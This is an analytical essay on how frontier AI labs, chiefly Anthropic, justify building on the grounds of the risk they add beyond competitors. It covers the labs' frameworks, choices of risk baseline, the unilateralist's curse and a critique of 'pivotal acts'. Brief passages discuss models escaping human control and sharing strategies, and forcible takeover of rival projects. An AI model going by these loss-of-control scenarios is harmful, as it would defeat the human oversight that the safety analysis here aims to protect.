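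The change was less abrupt than Anthropic suggests, because the rewrite gave a much larger role to an idea that was already in the policy. Anthropic writes that the earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", but version 2.2 contained an exception. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes the passage, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Even the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments.

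Anthropic also admits that the situation it fears, in which reckless developers overtake one that has paused, "has not yet arisen", though it considers this likely enough to prepare for. That may be sensible, but it means the company gave up a firm promise partly because of a forecast about its competitors.

### Risks "unavoidably posed" by others

In a footnote, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower "when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The argument depends on the word "unavoidably". Anthropic may be unable to avoid the risks from a rival's model because it can't order the rival to stop, but a government with that power could avoid them. Anthropic may even have been able to avoid them itself, if the rival built the model by copying Anthropic's work. In that case, Anthropic can't count those risks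 as unavoidable when it assesses its own.

The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use this argument without explaining it publicly. Every few months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. If it concludes there that the risk from the whole industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its own marginal effect on that risk, it must compare its models and precautions with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

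The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, must also explicitly approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the company's marginal contribution is small.

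These rules are worthwhile because outsiders can object to an argument only if they know the company is making it. But the required topics do not include how far competitors' abilities depend on Anthropic's own work. Without that information, nobody can tell which of the other risks are unavoidable.

A company has less need of the marginal argument while it can still say that its own models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims as part of its case about misaligned AI that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. These claims are about Anthropic's own models and don't depend on what other companies are doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, considered a separate danger, AI that automates research, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*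 (2026), and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low.

### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy contains commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will insist on a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying development if necessary. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could feasibly adopt,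 Anthropic will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay.

These promises don't cover at least one dangerous situation. Suppose two companies besides Anthropic are close to building highly capable models, and one of them is careless. Neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all careful. This seems at least as likely as the situations the appendix covers. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but this is weaker than a commitment.

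Anthropic's promise to wait applies only while it is in the lead. If competitors catch up by copying Anthropic's earlier work, that work will have helped release Anthropic from its duty to wait.

The threshold for a highly capable model also depends on a choice of baseline. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, probably because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress. Progress has to double relative to both a counterfactual baseline, which is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and a historical one, which is the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI gave such help.

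The two can differ a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress once reached 10 units a year without help from AI. Without AI tools it would since have slowed to 6 units, but with them it is 14. Progress is then 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the tools, but only 1.4 times as fast as the old record, so the models have not crossed the threshold. Anthropic clarified this in July, explaining that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. If other factors keep slowing progress, AI's help may keep the pace steady rather than speed it up.

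Small differences matter near the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an implied speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the August report. METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

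On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The appendix applies to highly capable models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so the company may soon have to decide whether it has a clear lead.

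### How other companies use the comparison

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond that already posed by competitors' models.

| Company | Version | How other models affect the company's precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It may lower safeguards if another developer crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
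| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if another developer's highly capable model lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | It counts a model as critical only if a threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download |
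| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. To lower its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that the other developer lacks comparable ones, find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support this.

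The last condition stops safeguards from weakening without limit. Suppose a careless company's safeguards stop 50% of dangerous requests and everyone else's stop 99%. If every other company followed OpenAI's rule, none could fall to 50%, but this condition alone would let them all fall to 51%. The most careless company would still set the standard. The condition about overall risk, which depends on a difficult forecast, would have to prevent most of that decline.

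Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, did not make its protocols conditional on what competitors did. In February 2025 the company added a sentence saying that its adoption of these protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and it removed that sentence in September. It still maintains that some precautions do society much less good unless the whole industry takes them. This is often true. If thieves can steal an equally dangerous model from any of ten companies, excellent security at one of them protects hardly anyone. But all ten can use this reasoning to delay improving their security.

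Meta's test is an especially strict version of the counterfactual account of harm, and it has trouble with the same cases. If two companies release models that are equally able to help a terrorist, the attack could still happen if either model were unavailable, because the other would remain. Neither model is "uniquely enabling", in Meta's terms, so neither counts as a critical risk. By the same test, neither of the two fires in *Kingston* would be uniquely enabling.

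### When total risk stays the same

Anthropic and OpenAI have defended lowering their safeguards by arguing that this would add little to the total risk if a rival had already lowered its own. To know this, a company has to measure the rival's capabilities and safeguards and then predict how people would react to the change. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hadn't yet determined whether the model had crossed one of the company's own thresholds. It knows much less about other companies' models, and has a commercial reason to overestimate the danger they pose.

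Even a perfect measurement of the baseline might not show that a company's safeguards are useless. When a rival's model would help a terrorist with a biological weapon, the company's safeguards make no difference only if the terrorist knows about that model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable. They consider the third unlikely because models with different strengths may be more dangerous in combination.

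The argument fits accidents poorly, because the number of accidents depends on how many people use a product. Suppose a careless company's chatbot has 10 million users and gives one in a million of them medical advice that kills them, while a careful company's chatbot has 100 million users and kills nobody. If the careful company lowers its standards to match, its chatbot is no worse than the one already on the market, but total deaths rise from 10 to 110.

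The same problem arises for loss of control. As with the two careless virus laboratories, two models that each have a small, independent chance of escaping human control are together nearly twice as dangerous as one. Several escaped models might also share code and strategies, which would make them harder to stop.

Williams and colleagues add that lowering safeguards could make a company easier to sue. A company that recognised a danger and then stopped guarding against it because a rival was careless could hardly claim later that the harm was unforeseeable.

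### Before AI or after it

Marginal risk can be measured against baselines other than competitors. *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (Jide Alaga and Michael Chen, 2025) distinguishes pre-AI from post-AI baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out the AI systems whose danger is in question, while a post-AI baseline includes existing systems, so it changes whenever somebody releases a new one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills millions was 1 in 1,000 before AI, and that the AI models of 2023 raised it to 1.1 in 1,000. A regulator then allows any new model that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. Ten companies each release a model, measure its risk honestly, and obey the rule.

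| Release | Yearly chance of an attack, per 1,000 | Compared with just before the release | Compared with 2023 | Compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.21 | +10% | +10% | +21% |
| 2nd | 1.33 | +10% | +21% | +33% |
| 5th | 1.77 | +10% | +61% | +77% |
| 10th | 2.85 | +10% | +159% | +185% |

Each company can truthfully say it raised the existing risk by only a tenth, though the ten releases together have more than doubled it. If the regulator had set the same limit relative to 2023, it would have approved the first model and rejected the second. The models of 2023 had already reached that limit relative to the world before AI.

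Risk can build up gradually simply because each company measures the risk it adds from the level the last one reached, even if the companies don't compete or lower their safeguards. Williams and colleagues compare this with the frog that supposedly fails to notice its water slowly heating up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

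Anthropic avoids this drift in at least one of its thresholds. That threshold concerns AI that could help a well-funded team develop a new chemical or biological weapon, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic defines "otherwise" in a footnote as a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Later models, from Anthropic or anyone else, don't change this baseline, though it isn't a pre-AI baseline, because the labs had already released capable chatbots by then.

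A fixed date has drawbacks. As the years pass, it becomes harder to estimate what a team could have done with the technology of 2023, particularly if medicine and policing have also changed. A post-AI baseline is also better for some decisions. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, a government gains little by banning another model that gives the same explanation. But it is a mistake to use such a comparison to decide how much danger people should have to accept.

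*Marginal Risk is BS* objects to excusing one dangerous project by pointing to others, which a post-AI baseline makes easy. But the increase in risk since 2023 is also a marginal risk, and measuring it makes the ten companies look worse. This suggests a narrower objection to the choice of baseline rather than to measuring marginal risk at all.

Other industries compare risks without letting the most careless firm set the standard. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new railway system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A regulator applying this rule would have rejected all ten models in the example, because each one raised the risk. The rule can also become stricter over time, since each safer system raises the standard for the next. A lab that compares itself with its weakest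 competitor instead gets a lower standard each time someone behaves worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers.

The railway rule would limit the risk from each system, but not the total risk from all of them. Twenty equally safe trains will have more accidents than ten. The rule also assumes that the existing level of danger is acceptable. People had lived with railways for well over a century and had some idea of what they were accepting, but nobody has that kind of experience with AI that can automate its own development.

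### Would rivals carry on without the leading labs?

Even a lab with a fixed baseline might say that its rivals will create the danger whatever it does. Which rivals matter depends on how many labs stop. If a single American lab stopped, its nearest rivals would be other American labs, which have their own chips and researchers, but if all the American labs stopped, the most important rivals would be in China.

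In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer propose asking instead what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. The answer depends on where Chinese labs get their abilities. Some come from their own chips, staff and data, and others from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips, espionage or the use of American models.

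The most disputed of these sources is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several.

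American officials and companies want stricter controls, which gives them a reason to stress the copying, while Chinese companies have an interest in playing it down. Still, the disagreement is mostly about how much distillation helps.

In a paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Tightened Export Controls Could Keep US Ahead in AI by 2028* quotes Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs "have remained close" by exploiting gaps in export controls and by distilling American models. If so, some of the competition that Anthropic cites as a reason to build exists because American labs built models worth copying. Anthropic wants to stop the copying and keep building, which may be the best policy, but it can't hold this view and also treat all of China's progress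 as something that would have happened without Anthropic.

How long a halt by American labs would delay AGI depends on how much Chinese labs rely on copying their models. As a rough example, suppose American labs are 24 months from AGI and Chinese labs are six months behind, keeping pace only because they copy American models. Without new models to copy, they would work at half the speed. If all the American labs stopped today, Chinese labs would take six months to reach the point where the Americans stopped, and then 48 months to do the rest on their own. AGI would arrive in 54 months instead of 24, a delay of two and a half years. If copying made no difference to their speed, AGI would arrive in 30 months, a delay of six months.

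These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how fast Chinese labs would progress on their own, but delays of this size could matter. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. On his view, a delay of two and a half years would help but not be enough.

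The evidence about distillation doesn't show that Chinese labs would give up if they could no longer copy American labs, because they might put more effort into their own research. It also doesn't show what one American lab would achieve by stopping alone, because Chinese labs could copy the others.

### Chips and ideas

Chinese labs also depend on American technology for their chips. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that, of three critical resources (computing power, energy and talent), China lagged meaningfully only in computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and expects this advantage to matter more as AI does more of the research. He concludes that the US lead is large enough for it to slow down, though he considers the possibility that China pools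 its chips or that export controls fail.

A US rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. This is one company's reported forecast, and Moonshot has reason to stress the damage if it hopes to see the rule relaxed. If the forecast is roughly right, governments can slow the rivals whose progress the labs call unavoidable.

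We can infer much less from it about a world without the leading labs, because the labs don't make the chips. If every American lab closed tomorrow, Nvidia would look for other buyers for its chips. Chinese labs might then get them more easily, unless the export controls held. Over a longer period the effect could be the opposite, because the labs' enormous demand has helped pay for better chips. Without that demand, everyone's progress might have been slower.

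Computing power may also matter less than it seems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in AI's abilities to better algorithms, though he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also discloses that the company trained most of its 2026 models with less computing power than outsiders had assumed.

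This evidence can support either side. If better algorithms let a lab do more with fewer chips, export controls will be less effective, and rivals will find it easier to carry on alone. But if the leading labs usually discover those algorithms first, and others learn them from publications or from staff who change jobs, rivals would progress more slowly without those labs.

Anthropic behaves as though its knowledge would help others. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use this confidential material to move faster. This suggests that its competitors don't already know everything it knows. It doesn't show how long they would take to find out for themselves, because a company has commercial reasons to keep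 secrets that would save its competitors even a few weeks.

### How labs change one another's plans

A lab can influence its competitors without sharing technical information. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races toward superintelligence, it induces others to race as well. If so, a competitor's speed is partly a response to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can't treat all of that speed as an independent reason to hurry.

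This influence can also make competitors safer. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can exert this pressure from second place. If that works nearly as well as leading, wanting to improve competitors' behaviour is only a weak reason to be ahead, though it is still a reason to run a successful lab.

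It is hard to measure whether this influence does more good than harm, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. But both effects are reasons not to treat competitors' conduct as fixed. A lab that takes credit for making its competitors more careful should also account for any haste it has caused.

Several companies have begun to discuss slowing down together. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow the pace of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A lab would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's figures,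 which labs rarely share. He also pointed out that this measure leaves out everything a model learns in later training.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

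None of this shows that the companies would stop. Safety teams and auditors can make AI development more careful without making it slower, and it is easy to praise a slowdown. The accord is voluntary, and none of the six companies is Chinese. Amodei adds that some forms of cooperation between companies are legally difficult without government support. Karpf, who denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable, doesn't think the industry should set its own pace, least of all under the direction of the company currently winning.

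The talks do weaken one version of the excuse. If OpenAI and Anthropic would each keep to a limit if the other did, neither can call the other's work an unavoidable part of the baseline without first trying to reach an agreement.

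## Whether holding back is as unilateral as building

An agreement between labs to slow down would also affect people who had no part in it. Patients hoping for a cure might wait longer without having been asked. A defender of AGI can therefore reply to critics that if building without everyone's consent is unilateral, so is holding back.

Several writers come close to this claim. Bostrom describes humanity's choice as one between "different risky trajectories, each exposing us to a different set of hazards". Some opponents of a pause go further, saying that as long as we know so little about the values future AIs will have, we have no more reason to delay than to hurry. They ask why delay should be the default. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) disagrees. It holds that people who want to build AGI must show that the risks are manageable, and that opponents don't have to show that they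 aren't. It also argues that some of the danger may come from general intelligence itself, so making AGI pursue the right goals would not settle whether to build it.

These arguments are about what humanity should do, but the charge of acting unilaterally is about who decides.

### Three meanings of "unilateral"

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives an example from Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had almost no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, partly for the hunting. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

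Austin's act was unilateral in three senses. He decided alone, without asking the other landowners. He settled the outcome for everyone, because nobody else could then keep the country free of rabbits. And he left other people worse off than before.

A neighbour who considered importing rabbits and chose not to would also have decided alone, and might have disappointed local hunters. But the decision would not have settled the matter, because Austin could still have imported rabbits. Whether it would have left the hunters worse off depends on the baseline. They would have lost nothing they already had, but they would have had less to shoot than if the neighbour had imported rabbits.

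If "unilateral" just means deciding alone, a lab that holds back without consulting anyone is as unilateral as a lab that builds, whether or not any option is the default. But this doesn't answer the critics, who object to a lab deciding alone on something that endangers everyone or that nobody else can undo. A lab also decides alone what to pay its staff, and hardly anyone calls that an imposition on humanity.

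### Four cases

The table applies these three meanings to four cases, using each of the four baselines for the last meaning. At the start of each case, other labs are trying to build AGI. The row for the rights baseline assumes that people have a right not to face grave danger without agreeing to it, but no right to have a lab invent cures for them.

| | One lab builds AGI | One lab abstains | States agree to halt | One actor forcibly stops all others |
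|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided alone? | Yes | Yes | No, though outsiders have no say | Yes |
| Settles the outcome for everyone? | Yes, if it succeeds first | No, while others can build | Yes, while the halt lasts | Yes, while it keeps control |
| Who is worse off than before (historical)? | Everyone exposed to the new danger | Nobody outside the lab | The labs, which lose work | Owners who lose property, and everyone now in the actor's power |
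| Who is worse off than otherwise (counterfactual)? | People at risk, if rivals would have created less danger | Patients, if rivals bring fewer cures; people at risk, if rivals are more careless | Patients whom AGI would have cured | Depends on whether the actor is more dangerous than the projects it stops |
| Who is worse off than the status quo? | Snapshot: people at risk. Trajectory: nobody, if the forecast includes this lab's AGI | Snapshot: nobody outside the lab. Trajectory: patients, if the forecast includes this lab's cures | Snapshot: the labs. Trajectory: patients, if the forecast includes AGI | Snapshot: owners and bystanders. Trajectory: depends on the forecast |
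| Who has less than they are owed (rights)? | People at risk who have not agreed | Nobody | Nobody, if the states stay within their authority | Bystanders, and perhaps the owners |

Most of these answers don't require deciding whether some default is privileged. The first two rows concern who made the decision and what other people can still do. In the other rows, once someone has chosen a baseline, the answer depends on facts, forecasts or rights.

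A defender of building AGI may claim that abstaining imposes on people just as building does. Whether the defender needs the premise that neither option is the default depends on the baseline. On the historical and rights baselines, one lab's abstention takes nothing from anyone outside the lab, so the defender has to deny that these baselines are any better justified than a forecast in which the lab's cures already exist. On the counterfactual baseline, the defender can drop the premise but needs evidence that rivals wouldn't supply the same cures.

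The second row is harder for the defender because it doesn't use a baseline. If "unilateral" means deciding the outcome for everyone, one lab that holds back isn't acting unilaterally as long as others can build.

The claim that not building AGI also decides for everyone applies much better to a worldwide halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. It says the delay would mean forgoing useful AI and could make some kinds of authoritarian rule easier, though it says that danger is smaller than on the world's present course. Patients whom the forgone AI might have saved might well feel that others had decided for them. But many governments would have made the decision together, and they could reverse it.

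### What one lab's abstention settles

*Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?* compares the race to build AGI with war. Wars usually leave every side worse off, even in the near term, which helps explain why they are fairly rare. More powerful AI, by contrast, keeps bringing in money up until extinction. Preventing AGI therefore requires everyone to refrain, and if only one company holds back, its competitors still decide the outcome.

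In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its strongest models. According to *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Anthropic said the vulnerability that had worried the government could already be reproduced in rival systems, though it had an interest in saying so. Suspending existing models also isn't the same as giving up on AGI. Still, if the company was right, even a government order to one lab left the danger in place.

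A lab with a decisive lead would be in a different position. Suppose one lab could build AGI this year and nobody else could for ten years. If it abstained, nobody would have AGI for a decade, and someone who died of cancer in the fifth year could not have gone to another company for a cure. The lab's abstention would be unilateral in the sense that it settled the outcome for that person, and a defender could say so without assuming anything about defaults. If the lead were three months, abstaining would settle the outcome for only that long.

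A lab that held back, even one with a ten-year lead, could change its mind the following year, perhaps because voters or a government had persuaded it to, whereas nobody could reverse the launch of a superintelligence that killed everyone. This difference matters for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't help a patient who dies during the delay.

A lab that was ten years ahead of everyone else would also lose its best excuse for building AGI, which is that a rival would have created the same danger this year. It would be as responsible for the danger if it built AGI as for withholding the cures if it abstained. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead and lacks a strong safety argument fits this reasoning.

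### The unilateralist's curse

Austin may have expected his rabbits to do more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues show that well-meaning people can cause too many such accidents even if their judgment is unbiased. Suppose that several actors could each take a step that would affect everyone, and that each will do so if it thinks the benefits exceed the harms. Some will misjudge, and if the step is harmful, one actor who is too optimistic is enough to cause the harm.

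They call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated what the item is worth. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With five actors and a 10% chance of error each, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With twenty actors it is 88%.

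The model measures the value of a step against the value of not taking it, but this comparison doesn't presuppose that not acting is the default. If building AGI is worth 10 less than not building it, then not building is worth 10 more than building, and the same labs will make the same mistakes however we describe the difference. The curse arises because any one actor can take the step, while all of them have to refrain to prevent it.

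Suppose instead that AGI would be good for people and that each of five labs independently has a 10% chance of wrongly abstaining. People miss out on AGI only if all five labs make that mistake, which has a chance of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Although each lab is as likely to be too cautious as too bold, a lab being too bold is far more likely to decide the outcome.

If the project needs everyone's cooperation, any one party can stop it by holding back. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. They describe such cases as "formally equivalent to the original unilateralist curse, with merely the sign reversed."

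| Who has the power to decide alone? | Chance that a harmful project goes ahead | Chance that a good project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can carry it out | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Any one of five can block it | 1 in 100,000 | 41% |

This mirror case is the best formal support for the idea that holding back can be as unilateral as acting. Opponents of AI regulation can fairly use it against a system in which five agencies must each approve a new model, which would block many good models. But it doesn't apply to a lab that declines to build AGI, because that lab has no veto over the others. It could apply to a company that made an essential component nobody else could supply.

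Any country capable of building AGI can veto a worldwide halt by continuing to build. If five countries have to comply and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly breaking the agreement, a halt that would have been good for everyone fails 41% of the time.

So the unilateralist's curse is a reason to be more suspicious of a lone decision to build than of a lone decision to abstain, even if we don't treat a world without AGI as the default. The strength of this reason depends on the model's assumptions. Labs hire from the same universities and read the same papers, so their errors are probably not independent. If all five labs always made the same mistake, the chance that at least one wrongly builds would be 10%, the same as for a single lab. The model also leaves out self-interest. If the prospect of profit raised each lab's chance of wrongly building to 30%, and their errors were independent,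 the chance that at least one wrongly builds would be 83%.

### Who gets a vote?

One remedy is for each actor to ask what it would mean if its own choice were decisive. Suppose that a project is as likely to be good as bad, and that five labs each judge it correctly 90% of the time. One lab judges it good. If the other four would have gone ahead had they agreed, and none has, then all four must have judged it bad. Given all five judgments, the chance that the project is good is only 1 in 730.

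*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that actors who reason in this way will not simply follow their own impressions, even if they know nothing about what the others think. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious such actors should be in one version of their model. A lone actor should go ahead if it estimates the project's value above zero. This threshold rises to 0.54 if two actors could go ahead and to 1 if four could, measured in standard deviations of their errors. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations.

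A frontier lab might say that none of this applies to it, because several of its competitors have also decided to build, so it is going along with the majority rather than defying the group.

Whether holding back is as unilateral as building depends on who belongs to the group. Bostrom and colleagues consider a vote among the actors able to carry out a project, but note that it might be skewed because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do it. This seems especially relevant to AGI, since a researcher who considers it too dangerous to build is unlikely to found a company to build it. A vote among frontier labs would therefore leave out many of the people who had decided against it.

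Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether everyone affected should vote. They imagine three actors who could go ahead with a project. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of people it would affect think it would do more harm than good. They don't settle who should vote, but they say it might seem morally better to include the millions.

They generally advise acting alone less often, but they consider a serious objection. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so deferring to those officials would have kept the papers secret. One reply to the objection is that many outsiders might have voted for the leak. A lab that sees itself as a brave dissenter can't easily use this reply, because few Americans tell pollsters they want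 superhuman AI as soon as possible.

People can also hold back together. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its dangers. The pause ended after they met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The dangers of AGI may be much harder to resolve in a few months, and the companies building it have far more money at stake than the microbiologists did.

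### If AGI is coming anyway

The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that a project has the same value whoever carries it out. Many labs would reject this because they think it matters a great deal who builds AGI. We first consider what follows if it doesn't matter, then turn to their reply.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and an 80% chance of curing most diseases, whichever lab builds it. Let q be the chance that somebody else builds AGI if one lab abstains. If that lab abstains, the chance of catastrophe is 20q% and the chance of the cures is 80q%.

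| Chance that others build (q) | Catastrophe if the lab abstains | Cures if the lab abstains | What the lab adds by building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 20 points of catastrophe, 80 points of cures |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 10 points of catastrophe, 40 points of cures |
| 90% | 18% | 72% | 2 points of catastrophe, 8 points of cures |
| 100% | 20% | 80% | Nothing |

If q is the probability that others will build AGI anyway, then as q rises, the danger and the cures added by the lab shrink in the same proportion. So a defender who says both that others will build AGI anyway and that patients will die if this lab stops is using two different values of q.

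If a lab's work brings AGI forward by two years, both the cures and the danger arrive two years earlier. Waiting may also give researchers time to reduce the danger, in which case building AGI sooner increases it.

Critics of the labs can make the same mistake in reverse. Someone who says that one lab could make humanity much safer by stopping can't also say that patients would lose nothing because other labs would supply the cures. A critic could avoid the inconsistency by arguing that the cures don't require AGI. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* recommends that companies concentrate on specialised tools, such as AI that predicts how proteins fold, which help human scientists without replacing them. Whether such tools could cure as many diseases as AGI is a scientific question that an argument about consistency can't settle.

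The labs' best reply is that they change how safe AGI is, not when it arrives. Suppose rivals' AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful lab's AGI has a 10% chance. If rivals are certain to build AGI unless the careful lab builds it first, the careful lab halves the risk by building. It can then say, without contradicting itself, that AGI is coming anyway and that its own work matters.

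Building can reduce the risk even if the rivals might fail to build AGI. If the careful lab abstains and its rivals build AGI with probability q, the risk is 20q%, so building at a risk of 10% is safer if q is above 50%. In general, q must exceed the careful lab's risk divided by its rivals', so a lab that is only slightly safer must be very confident that others would build AGI in its place to justify building it. If the lab's risk is 18%, for example, building reduces the danger only if q is above 90%.

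One commenter on the essay recommends this strategy. If Google builds an AGI that does only what Google wants, another company can sell one that does what its customers want, and people will buy that one. The commenter thinks it is "much more robust" to make sure somebody builds a good product than to try to stop everyone from building bad ones.

However, the calculation assumes that the careful lab's AGI replaces its rivals'. If a rival builds its own AGI anyway, and the two dangers are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%, which is higher than the 20% risk from the rival alone. Another participant in the discussion expected somebody to build a badly aligned AGI eventually, and thought that individuals or small groups would be able to build AGI within ten years of governments and large companies. Selling a better product may take customers away from them, but it won't stop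 them from experimenting.

A lab that relies on this argument therefore has to explain what would stop the others. Its own AGI might help make the world more secure, or governments might step in once they saw what AGI could do. Some people in AI safety have suggested a more direct method.

### Stopping everyone else

A pivotal act is a single act by one party that is large enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. In the most discussed example, the first lab to build an AGI it can control uses it to shut down every other AGI project, perhaps by hacking into their computers or sending tiny robots to destroy their chips. The argument for doing so is that an unsafe AGI could kill everyone, and if other projects continue, one of them will probably build one, so the first lab should stop them while it can.

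One prominent critic accepted those premises but rejected the conclusion. The critic argued that a lab would probably develop other surprising abilities on its way to AGI. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who might then help to regulate the technology, so the lab wouldn't have to do everything by force. The critic also thought that merely planning a pivotal act would be dangerous. Rival labs that feared sabotage would race harder and take more risks. The lab would also need to hire people who were willing to attack other companies, and its managers might reasonably worry about what those people would do if they came to distrust the lab.

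The critic did not object to humanity having some way to shut down a runaway AI in an emergency, but thought the labs should not plan it. They thought it would be safer for many states and companies to divide the work, with each making changes in its own territory.

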